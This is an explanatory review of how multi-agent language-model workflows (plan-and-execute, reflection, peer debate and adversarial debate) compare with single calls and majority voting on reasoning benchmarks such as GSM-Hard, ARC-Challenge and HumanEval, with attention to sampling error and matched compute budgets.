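# Debate, reflection and plan-and-execute: how multi-agent workflows compare in accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, and when adversarial debate hurts

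## The four workflows and how their accuracy is measured

A multi-agent workflow is a fixed pattern of calls to a language model. Each call has a role, such as planner, critic, debater or judge, and the pattern ends in a single answer. The idea comes from human practice, where people often catch mistakes they would otherwise miss by making a plan, asking a second reader or arguing with colleagues. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of maths, science and coding questions with an answer key, to test whether the same holds for language models. The results depend on the workflow, the model and, more than one might expect, what the workflow is compared with.

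### One model, several agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The sampling temperature $T$ controls the draw by making the probability of a token with score $z$ proportional to $\exp(z/T)$. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the higher score. Above 0, the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Methods that collect several answers from one model rely on this variation, because at temperature 0 the answers would be nearly identical.

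Tokens are also the usual measure of how much computation a workflow uses, and using more of them can raise accuracy, as thinking mode shows. In this mode the model writes out its reasoning, often at great length, before it answers. The *AIME* leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI uses questions from a US school mathematics competition. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.88% without thinking and 95.42% with it, and the average answer grew from about 1,300 tokens to about 17,700. Thinking happens within a single call, so a model in thinking mode is still one model answering alone.

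A developer can create several agents from one model by calling it with different role prompts. A role prompt is a set of instructions placed before the question, such as "you are a refiner" followed by a request to check a solution. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $A_i(\cdot) = M(\pi_i, \cdot)$, where agent $i$ is the model $M$ running under the role prompt $\pi_i$. The planner and the critic may therefore be the same network, with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. Agents don't share a memory, so an agent can see another agent's work only if the workflow copies that work into its prompt. The four workflows differ mainly in what they copy and which agents receive it.

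### The four workflows, step by step

Below, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the final answer, in notation adapted from Li and colleagues. One invented problem illustrates all four workflows. Pencils come in packs of 3, and a pack costs 2 euros. Maya buys 12 pencils and pays with a 10-euro note. How much change does she get? She needs 4 packs, which cost 8 euros, so the answer is 2. A tempting mistake is to subtract the 4 packs from the 10 euros and answer 6.

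**Plan-and-execute** uses two agents:

$$z = \text{Planner}(x), \qquad y = \text{Executor}(x, z)$$

The planner sees only the question and writes a plan $z$ without doing the calculations. The plan is to find how many packs make 12 pencils, multiply that number by the price of a pack, and subtract the result from 10. The executor sees the question and the plan, calculates 4, 8 and 2 for the three steps, and answers 2. Nothing in this workflow checks the plan, so if the planner leaves out the multiplication, an executor that follows the steps faithfully will answer 6.

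**Reflection** starts from a finished answer:

$$y_0 = \text{Reasoner}(x), \qquad f = \text{Reviser}(x, y_0), \qquad y = \text{Reviser}(x, y_0, f)$$

Suppose the reasoner answers 6. The reviser receives the question and that solution, with a request to look for errors in logic, common sense or reasoning. Its feedback $f$ is that the solution treats 4, a number of packs, as a sum of money. A further call then produces the revised answer, 2. The reviser gets the same request even when the first answer is right, and a critique that reports a nonexistent error can change a correct answer of 2 to 6.

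**Peer debate**, which Li and colleagues call interactive debate, has $N$ agents of equal standing. Each first answers alone. Then, for $R$ rounds, each reads the others' latest answers and gives its own again:

$$y_i^{(0)} = A_i(x), \qquad y_i^{(r)} = A_i\big(x,\ \text{the others' answers from round } r-1\big)$$

A vote over the last round's answers decides the final answer. Suppose three agents begin with 2, 2 and 6, and the correct answer is 2. The third agent reads two solutions that multiply by the price and changes its answer to 2, which is a corrective flip. Each of the other two reads one right solution and one wrong one. If either switches from 2 to 6, that is a harmful flip. A vote on the opening answers would already have returned 2, so debate could only keep the result right or make it wrong. Debate improves the result only when it turns a wrong majority into a right one.

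Li and colleagues use another agent, an aggregator, to count the votes, although a simple program could easily do it. The aggregator is instructed to pick the most frequent answer but does not always do so. They print one science question on which it chose a different option from the one most of the debaters favoured.

**Adversarial debate** assigns the disagreement in advance. An affirmative agent proposes an answer, a negative agent opposes it, the two exchange rebuttals, and a judge reads the transcript and decides:

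$$a_0 = \text{Aff}(x), \quad n_0 = \text{Neg}(x, a_0), \quad a_r = \text{Aff}(x, n_{r-1}), \quad n_r = \text{Neg}(x, a_r), \quad y = \text{Judge}(x, \text{transcript})$$

If the affirmative agent wrongly answers 6, the debate works as intended: the negative agent has a reason to look for the missing multiplication, and the judge sees both versions. If the affirmative agent correctly answers 2, the negative agent still has to object, because Li and colleagues' prompts give it the first answer with the words "You disagree with my answer." It may then argue fluently for 6, and the judge has to choose between a correct solution and a wrong one produced only because the negative agent was told to disagree. Some papers call this pattern competitive or multi-persona debate.

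The patterns also differ a good deal in the number of calls they make.

| Workflow | What agents read besides the question | What settles the answer | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model inference | nothing | the one answer | 1 |
| Plan-and-execute | the plan | the executor | 2 |
| Reflection | the first answer, then the critique | the reviser | 3 |
| Peer debate | the other agents' latest answers | a vote | $N(R+1)$, plus 1 if a model counts the votes |
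| Adversarial debate | the opponent's latest argument | the judge | $2(R+1)+1$ |

Papers differ on whether the independent answers count as a round. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) counts them as round one, so its debates with three agents and three rounds have $N=3$ and $R=2$ in the notation above, and produce nine answers.

### Majority voting

A much simpler way to use nine calls is to ask the model the same question nine times independently and take the most frequent answer. When the samples all come from a single model, researchers call this self-consistency.

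The arithmetic is old; the Marquis de Condorcet set it out for juries in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number $n$ of independent voters, each right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Majority voting improves accuracy when each voter is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time. With five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, exactly four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%, so the majority is right in about 68% of cases. With nine such voters, this rises to about 73%, and it approaches 100% as more are added. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in about 32% of cases with five voters and 27% with nine.

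Most benchmark questions allow more than two answers, which helps the vote because the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, picks the right answer about 51% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that the votes are independent. Samples from one model are drawn separately but share its tendencies, so their chance of being right varies from question to question. Suppose a model answers two-way questions with 90% accuracy on one half of a test and 30% on the other, averaging 60% as in the first example. A majority vote over five samples raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half. The overall score is about 58%, which is worse than a single call. Researchers therefore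 can't predict from an average score how much voting will help, and have to run the vote to find out.

### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks recur in this literature, and three of them test mathematics. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 questions in its test set. GSM-Hard uses the same problems with larger, more awkward numbers, which makes the calculation harder without changing the reasoning. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and two versions a year make a set of 30. According to Vals AI, the median contestant has historically solved four to six of the 15.

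Four more are multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of a collection of grade-school science questions, and Li and colleagues used 1,172 of them in their tests. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The set includes only questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page. MMLU covers academic subjects, with four options per question. One sample question, on US GDP per head in 1850, is closer to trivia than to reasoning. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, with five options per question.

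HumanEval, the coding benchmark, has 164 short programming tasks. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all of the task's unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code returns. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. HumanEval+ has the same tasks with more tests.

The strongest models have nearly saturated several of these benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. It converts the ratio $R$ into an index, $\exp(-R^2)$, which is close to 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, and the paper gives HumanEval as a familiar example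 of rapid saturation. Vals AI has stopped running AIME and GPQA-Diamond on new models, after top scores of 98.13% and 95.45%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU. Developers of newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report an MMLU score.

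Answer keys contain mistakes, so a perfect score is usually out of reach. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, puts the practical ceiling of most benchmarks at 90 to 95%. If a model already scores 95% on such a test, a workflow has almost nothing left to correct, and some of the remaining errors may be in the key.

Many workflow studies use small models mainly because these models still make enough mistakes for a workflow to correct. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers can measure whether debate helps only where models can still fail. Their 23 models range from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and their accuracy when working alone runs from roughly 30% to 92%. All are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, which makes the experiments repeatable and cheap enough to run by the thousand. Even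 small models now score close to the maximum on some easier tests. The 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues studied gets 93.56% on GSM8K without thinking mode, against 61.71% on GSM-Hard. The drawback of using small models is that most of the evidence comes from models well below the current frontier, and a workflow that corrects a weak model's mistakes may help a strong model less because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

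### Points, noise and the right baseline

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and a change in it can be given in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. When Li and colleagues switched on thinking mode, their model went from 18 correct answers out of 30 on AIME (60.00%) to 26 (86.67%). That is a gain of 26.67 percentage points, or a relative gain of 44%. Their table prints the change as "+26.67%", which readers could easily mistake for the relative gain. From here on, "point" means percentage point.

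AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and small gains mean little unless researchers repeat the test many times. Repetition matters on larger sets too, because answers vary between runs at any temperature above 0. Lambert gives a standard deviation between runs of 1.48 points for GPQA and 0.22 for MMLU. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 points. Ferreira and colleagues use 100 questions per task, but they reduce this uncertainty by giving every method the same questions and averaging over all 23 models.

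Grading can also bias a comparison. A debater often quotes its peers' answers before it states its own, so a program that takes the first answer may grade a peer's answer instead of the debater's. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues take the last answer in the response. Li and colleagues use a second language model to check answers against the answer key, which handles unusual formats better but can make its own mistakes.

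The choice of baseline matters more than any of this. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a peer debate that generates nine answers scores 73%. The debate beats a single call by 13 points. But a majority vote over nine independent samples would also score about 73% if the voting formula's assumptions hold, in which case the agents gained nothing by reading each other's work. If the debate scored 70%, it would still beat the single call by 10 points, but it would do worse than voting on the same number of answers without discussion. A comparison with a single call therefore can't separate the effect of the roles and messages from the effect of the extra computation.

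A fair comparison needs a matched budget, meaning that both methods may use the same amount of computation. Ferreira and colleagues compare each debate of three agents and three rounds with a vote over nine samples. Li and colleagues compare their workflows only with a single call, so their results cannot separate the effect of a workflow's design from the effect of its extra calls.

Whether two workflows have the same budget depends on the unit used to measure it. In Ferreira and colleagues' pairing, debate and voting produce the same number of answers, and debate writes only 1.06 times as many tokens. But debate uses 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because every agent rereads its peers' solutions in each round, and it takes 1.6 times as long. Matching total tokens would give the vote about thirty samples instead of nine. The formal measure of compute use in Li and colleagues' paper adds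 up the lengths of the messages that agents write, which leaves out this rereading. Matching the number of answers is therefore fairly favorable to debate, and a debate that only ties with a vote on those terms uses more tokens in total to reach the same accuracy.

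## Four workflows tested on one 7B model

In January 2026, Li and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology published a test of all four workflows on the same 7B model and the same questions. Reflection raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, as did peer debate by smaller amounts. Adversarial debate lowered accuracy on all three. Plan-and-execute raised accuracy substantially on code but lowered it substantially on science questions. Some of these differences are large enough to trust, but others amount to only a few problems.

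### The model and the setup

The model is openPangu-Embedded-7B version 1.1 (Pangu-7B from here on), an open-weight model from Huawei with 7 billion parameters. *Pangu Embedded* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes its training. The team first fine-tuned the model on solutions from a stronger "teacher" model, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In a second stage, the team gave the same network a fast mode for routine questions and a slow mode for hard ones. Users can pick a mode or let the model choose based on the question's difficulty.

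For their thinking mode, Li and colleagues used Pangu-7B's automatic setting, which still let the model answer easy questions quickly. In their other condition, they switched long reasoning off. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* that the model still works in steps in that condition, but in a condensed form.

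All the prompts were zero-shot, with no worked examples, and the temperature and other sampling settings were the model's defaults. For maths and science, a larger open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, marked each answer right or wrong against the answer key, at temperature 0. For coding, a program extracted the code from the response and ran the unit tests on it. If the program found no usable code, Qwen3-32B tried to extract some, with instructions not to change it. This procedure could lower reflection's coding scores, because a reviser that approved a correct first solution without printing the code again would score zero. Li and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

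Pangu-7B was tested alone on nine benchmarks with answer keys, but the workflows were tested on only three: GSM-Hard, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval. The workflows were not tested on AIME or GPQA-Diamond.

### Results without thinking mode

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the single model in points.

| Workflow | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 61.71 | 86.86 | 84.15 |
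| Reflection | 67.78 (+6.07) | 91.81 (+4.95) | 89.02 (+4.87) |
| Plan-and-execute | 63.38 (+1.67) | 79.35 (−7.51) | 92.68 (+8.53) |
| Peer debate | 62.09 (+0.38) | 90.27 (+3.41) | 85.37 (+1.22) |
| Adversarial debate | 48.37 (−13.34) | 82.51 (−4.35) | 78.66 (−5.49) |

Plan-and-execute has both the largest gain in the table and the second-largest loss. Li and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks, since a planner can usefully list the parts of a short program in advance, but a rigid plan gets in the way of commonsense reasoning. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the scores. On a grade-school science question with four options, a planner may have little to do except steer the executor towards one of them.

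The largest loss in accuracy came from adversarial debate on GSM-Hard, probably because the negative agent has to object even when the first answer is right. On ARC-Challenge, though, plan-and-execute scored about 3 points lower than adversarial debate.

The GSM-Hard column needs some caution because its scores depend partly on arithmetic with large numbers. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) created the benchmark in *PAL* by enlarging the numbers in GSM8K. They then compared a model's reasoning on 25 questions with and without the large numbers. In 16 of them the written reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had the right method but got the arithmetic wrong.

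The new numbers also produced some absurd questions, such as ones in which a salary comes out negative. *Language hooks* (2024) took 500 GSM-Hard questions and removed those with a negative or non-integer answer, which left 326. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 44.2% on the full sample and 53.4% on the filtered one, which implies that it got only about 27% of the removed questions right.

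Pangu-7B shows a similar oddity. In thinking mode it solves 26 of 30 AIME problems but only 65.88% of GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school problems with big numbers. Many of the misses on GSM-Hard are probably not reasoning errors. This matters for workflows with a critic, because the reviser is prompted to look for errors of common sense. If the answer key expects a negative salary, a critic that works well will flag the "correct" answer as an error. Reflection still gained 6 points on GSM-Hard, but a cleaner version of the test could change the results for both reflection and adversarial debate.

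### Which differences exceed sampling error

Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.61 points, so plan-and-execute's gain of 8.53 points means it solved 14 more problems, and peer debate's gain of 1.22 points means it solved two more. Whether either gain is meaningful depends on how much the score would vary by chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

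$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The single model's standard error on HumanEval is $\sqrt{0.8415 \times 0.1585 / 164} = 0.0285$, or about 2.9 points. It is 1.3 points on GSM-Hard and 1.0 on ARC-Challenge, which have many more questions.

A comparison between two methods needs the error of the difference between them. Following Miller, for methods $A$ and $B$ this is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

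where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results, question by question. If the methods had answered unrelated sets of questions, $\rho$ would be 0, and the error of the difference would be about 1.4 times the error of one score. In this study every workflow answered the same questions as the single model. Two methods usually find the same questions hard, which makes $\rho$ positive and the error smaller.

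The published tables give only totals, which aren't enough to calculate $\rho$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single score. Using this rule in place of a calculated $\rho$ amounts to assuming a $\rho$ of 0.5 when the two scores are similar. The rule is an approximation here because Wang's pairs were mostly different models, whereas this comparison uses one model under different prompts.

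By the usual convention, a gap counts as clear if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The next table applies this threshold to the results without thinking mode, using the single model's standard error. It shows each gap as a number of questions, calculated from the published percentages.

| | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
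|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,319 | 1,172 | 164 |
| Standard error of the single model's score | 1.3 points | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Smallest clear gap, same questions | 2.6 points (35 questions) | 1.9 points (23) | 5.6 points (10) |
| Smallest clear gap, unrelated questions | 3.7 points (49 questions) | 2.7 points (33) | 7.9 points (13) |
| Reflection | +80 | +58 | +8 |
| Plan-and-execute | +22 | −88 | +14 |
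| Peer debate | +5 | +40 | +2 |
| Adversarial debate | −176 | −51 | −9 |

Seven of the twelve gaps are clear: those for reflection and adversarial debate on GSM-Hard, all four workflows on ARC-Challenge, and plan-and-execute on HumanEval. All seven also pass the stricter test for unrelated questions. Chance could easily produce one false alarm in twelve comparisons, but is unlikely to produce seven.

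Plan-and-execute's coding gain is statistically significant at the 5% level even under the least favourable assumption, which is that it and the single model failed entirely different problems. The single model failed 26 problems and plan-and-execute failed 12, so in that case 26 results improved and 12 got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 12 would occur about 3.4% of the time.

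The other HumanEval results are much weaker. Reflection's difference of eight problems falls short of the threshold, and adversarial debate's difference of nine falls just short. Both deserve to be taken somewhat seriously because they point the same way as the clearer results on the other two benchmarks. Peer debate's difference of two problems is not evidence of an effect. Luo and colleagues, at Tianjin University, ran openPangu-Embedded-7B (possibly a different version) by itself on HumanEval with thinking turned off, and it scored 85.37%. Li and colleagues report the same score for peer debate, so the model's score without debate differed between the two labs by as much as it changed when Li and colleagues added peer debate.

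Averaging repeated runs would have reduced the noise from sampling the answers. For two typical models that each get about half of HumanEval right, Wang estimates that averaging cuts the smallest detectable gap from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Li and colleagues report a single score for each workflow and no error bars.

### Results with thinking mode

With thinking mode on, the single model improved on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues then report only one workflow for each.

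| Benchmark | Single model, thinking | Workflow, thinking | Change in points | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 65.88 | Plan-and-execute, 64.52 | −1.36 | −18 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.02 | Peer debate, 91.55 | +1.53 | +18 |
| HumanEval | 95.73 | Reflection, 91.46 | −4.27 | −7 |

The paper interprets these results as diminishing returns, where further exchanges may add more noise than useful evidence once the model finds good solutions by itself. That may well be true, but the evidence is weak because the changes on GSM-Hard and ARC-Challenge are both within sampling error.

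The HumanEval loss is harder to judge. The model left seven problems unsolved with thinking alone and 14 with reflection. If reflection failed the same seven plus seven new ones, chance would produce a difference this large about 1.6% of the time. If it solved two of the original seven but failed nine others, the figure is 6.5%, above the usual 5% threshold. The published totals fit either case. The baseline is also uncertain, because Luo and colleagues measured 92.68% for the model in its automatic mode, which is five fewer problems solved than Li and colleagues measured. Against that baseline, reflection would have solved two fewer problems instead of seven fewer.

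The choice of workflows is also odd, because on each benchmark the only result reported with thinking is for the workflow that came second without it. The results with thinking therefore leave out the best workflows, which were reflection on GSM-Hard and ARC-Challenge and plan-and-execute on HumanEval. Li and colleagues give no reason for the selection. Nine of the twelve possible results are missing, including all those for adversarial debate, so the study doesn't show whether the best workflows still help when the model thinks first.

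Thinking alone can also be compared with the workflows run without thinking. On HumanEval, thinking alone scored 95.73%, solving 11 more problems than reflection and five more than plan-and-execute. On these numbers, a developer who can switch thinking on has little reason to build a workflow for code instead. On GSM-Hard, reflection without thinking scored 67.78% against 65.88% for thinking alone, and on ARC-Challenge it scored 91.81% against 90.02%. Those leads are close to the sampling error, so the two approaches look about equally good on maths and science.

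### Testing one role at a time

A workflow's score doesn't show how much each agent contributed. To measure this, Li and colleagues swapped the model in one role at a time and kept the rest of the workflow fixed. They compared the original 7B model with two others of about the same size, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, the latter trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

In the reviser and aggregator tests, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the first solutions and debate messages once, and each model then revised the same solutions or summarized the same debates. Planning needed a different setup because the executor's answer depends on the plan it receives. The executor therefore ran afresh on each plan, at temperature 0 so that random sampling would not affect the comparison.

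| Model in the role | Reviser (HumanEval) | Aggregator (ARC-Challenge) | Planner (GSM-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 92.07 | 91.38 | 68.69 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 86.59 | 92.58 | 67.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.27 | 92.15 | 69.07 |

The reviser scores differ by almost 13 points, or 21 problems. The aggregator scores differ by 1.2 points and the planner scores by 1.1, both within sampling error. Li and colleagues conclude that revision is harder for a model than planning or aggregation, and that Pangu-7B is particularly good at it, which would explain why reflection works well with that model.

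The wide spread among revisers could also mean that the three models differ more in coding than in science or arithmetic, because each role was tested on a different benchmark. Revisers were tested on HumanEval, where a strong coder can succeed by ignoring the first solution and writing a new program, without being good at criticism. The paper doesn't report how the saved first solutions scored, so it doesn't show how much each reviser improved them. Qwen2.5-7B was also at a disadvantage because it alone was revising its own work and may have missed the same errors the second time.

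GSM-Hard is a poor test of planners. If the main difficulty is arithmetic, as Gao and colleagues found for an earlier model, then any competent plan will do and the score depends on the executor's calculations. One result supports this. With Pangu-7B as planner, the role test scored 68.69%, but the full plan-and-execute workflow with the same model scored only 63.38%. The difference of about 70 questions is well beyond sampling error. A change in the executor must have caused it, either the lower temperature or the use of a different model, and that change mattered far more than the choice of planner.

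Three models do about equally well as the aggregator, which is unsurprising because the aggregator only has to count votes. An exact count of the votes in the same saved debates would have been more useful, because it would show how many questions the aggregators get wrong by overruling the majority.

Li and colleagues offer one more explanation of Pangu-7B's strength. They built a separate test, MIMeBench, from 100 reading passages in Chinese civil service exams. The model has to write one correct statement of the passage's main idea and three plausible wrong ones, and another model grades them out of 40. Pangu-7B scored 24.26, Qwen2.5-7B 22.20 and DeepSeek-7B 21.53. They argue that telling close alternatives apart is a foundation of good reasoning. But DeepSeek-7B did 7 points better than Qwen2.5-7B in the reviser role despite its lower MIMeBench score, which is evidence against this skill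 being what makes a good reviser. None of the four workflows ran on MIMeBench, so it adds little to the comparison between them.

### Token costs

Li and colleagues also counted the tokens that the agents wrote, mainly for ARC-Challenge without thinking mode. Reflection used few tokens and was the most accurate. Plan-and-execute used about as few and was the least accurate. Peer debate was almost as accurate as reflection but used many more tokens on average. Adversarial debate used the most tokens and scored well below both reflection and peer debate. The paper reports similar patterns on GSM-Hard and HumanEval.

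Averages understate debate's token use problem, because a few runs become extremely long. Most runs on ARC-Challenge fall into two groups, one at roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and the other at 6,000 to 10,000. The longest debates reach about 70,000 tokens, some twenty times the length of a typical run in the shorter group. Question length explains little of this variation, since runs on questions of similar length use very different numbers of tokens. Li and colleagues attribute it to the exchange between agents, where more turns produce more text and long messages lead to long replies, so the transcript keeps growing. Reflection has a fixed number of steps and only a few outliers, so its token use is much easier to predict.

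Wrong answers are heavily concentrated among the runs that used the most tokens. The same holds in thinking mode, where failed attempts used substantially more tokens than successful ones in every workflow tested. Li and colleagues attribute this to hard questions, which make a model both write more and fail more often, so the pattern is not evidence that the extra tokens caused the errors. Many long runs may still have produced correct answers, since even the least accurate workflow on ARC-Challenge got 79% of the questions right.

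Repetition loops may explain a small part of the tail. Luo and colleagues found that openPangu models sometimes repeat a phrase until the output ends. Across the models and settings they tested, 18% of these responses were correct, compared with 87% of the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model did this in fewer than 2.5% of its HumanEval responses. But Li and colleagues set the length limit to the model's maximum, so a loop could run for a very long time, and a workflow with many calls has more chances to start one.

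### Limits of the comparison

The paper lists its reliance on Pangu-7B as a limitation. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 96.33% on its own, while Pangu-7B never exceeded 91.81% with any workflow. Replacing the model would have improved accuracy more than adding agents to it. Some of the mistakes that reflection and peer debate corrected may also be peculiar to Pangu-7B.

Each workflow also had only one set of prompts, so the results compare four particular implementations. For instance, peer debaters receive the other agents' solutions as "additional information" and aren't told to check them, while the reviser is explicitly told to look for errors. That instruction could explain part of reflection's lead over peer debate, and debate might do better if its prompts included the same instruction.

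However, reflection's lead can't come from extra calls, because it makes three while even the smallest peer debate with an aggregator makes five. Reflection answered 75 more questions correctly than peer debate on GSM-Hard. It led by 18 questions on ARC-Challenge and six on HumanEval, which is too few to show a clear difference.

But without a majority vote as a baseline, extra calls could explain much of either workflow's gain over the single model. Peer debate's gain of 3.41 points on ARC-Challenge is the result most in doubt. In the debate that Li and colleagues print, three agents and an aggregator make seven calls. A majority vote on the three opening answers would have needed only three calls and might have produced the same gain.

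## Peer debate compared with a majority vote

Researchers have compared peer debate with a majority vote over the agents' opening answers, and in most of their tests the vote is at least as accurate as the full debate. A possible explanation comes from a simple mathematical model, in which discussion doesn't change agents' expected chance of being right if they only count their peers' answers. Li and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote.

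### The 2023 proposal

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced peer debate in roughly the form that later studies use. In its main experiments, three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model, debated for two rounds.

The gains from peer debate over a single agent looked large. In tests of 100 problems each, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic with two-digit numbers, from 77% to 85% on GSM8K, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU.

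Du and colleagues included a majority vote as a baseline, but only on three reasoning tasks: arithmetic, GSM8K and choosing chess moves. On GSM8K the vote scored 81%, achieving half of debate's 8-point gain. The other half amounts to four questions, or about one standard error. They did not test a vote on MMLU, so the source of debate's gain there is unclear. They also acknowledged that debate takes more computation than a single call and that the agents sometimes confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

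These results are now mostly of historical interest because the model is old and the tests were small. The protocol has lasted much better, and later researchers analyzed it in detail.

### Separating the vote from the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how discussion affects accuracy by comparing the result of a debate with a majority vote on the opening answers of the same number of agents.

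They used five agents, all running the same model at temperature 1.0, and tested both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. Four of the seven benchmarks were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and the professional medicine and formal logic parts of MMLU. The fifth was an arithmetic test that used expressions such as $a + b \times c + d - e \div f$ with numbers up to 30. The other two were HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and HH-RLHF, which shows two chatbot replies and asks which is more helpful or less harmful.

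Choi and colleagues also varied which agents' responses each agent reads. In the fully connected layout, which Du and colleagues used, every agent reads all the others' responses. In the sparse layout, the agents form a ring and each reads only its neighbours' responses. In the centralised layout, one agent collects the others' responses and writes the updated answer each round. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

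| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Vote over five opening answers | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Fully connected debate, 2 rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| Fully connected debate, 5 rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.60 | 67.52 |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.51 | 60.94 |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.72 | 56.70 |

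The vote has the highest average for both models and needs the fewest answers of the multi-agent methods. It uses five, while fully connected debate uses 15 for two rounds and 30 for five. Longer debates did worse than shorter ones in both the fully connected and sparse layouts. With Qwen2.5-7B, five rounds in either layout had a lower average than a single agent.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks, though. The next table compares the vote with two rounds of fully connected debate on each benchmark.

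| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 99.00 | 76.00 | 89.00 | 82.00 |
| GSM8K (300) | 94.00 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 79.33 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 79.41 | 80.51 | 81.99 | 78.68 |
| Formal logic (126) | 53.97 | 55.56 | 51.59 | 52.38 |
| HellaSwag (300) | 80.33 | 80.33 | 69.33 | 67.67 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 83.00 | 85.67 | 78.00 | 72.67 |
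| HH-RLHF (300) | 48.67 | 49.67 | 49.67 | 52.33 |

Debate did much worse than the vote on the two maths tests. On the other five, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.3% with debate and 69.1% with the vote, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7% with debate and 66.1% with the vote. Both differences are about one standard error. Debate therefore appears to tie with the vote on multiple-choice questions and do worse on maths. HH-RLHF adds little to either conclusion, because all its scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

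The centralised layout did worst, and with Qwen2.5-7B its losses were again in maths. After two rounds it scored 43% on arithmetic, against 81.4% for a single agent, yet it slightly beat the majority vote on professional medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. With Llama-3.1-8B the losses were broader. On professional medicine it scored 58.5% after five rounds, against 74.4% for a single agent. Choi and colleagues don't explain these losses. A likely reason is that a mistake by the central agent reaches every other agent, so a vote no longer combines separate attempts.

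Debate and the vote mostly tied in the rest of their tests. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, two rounds of fully connected debate scored 94.00% on GSM8K, and the vote scored 94.33%. Debate among three GPT-4 agents scored within about 1.5 points of the vote on all four benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B agents given different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate answered five more questions correctly than the vote on professional medicine, but with a similar mix of personas it scored 13 points lower than the vote on GSM8K.

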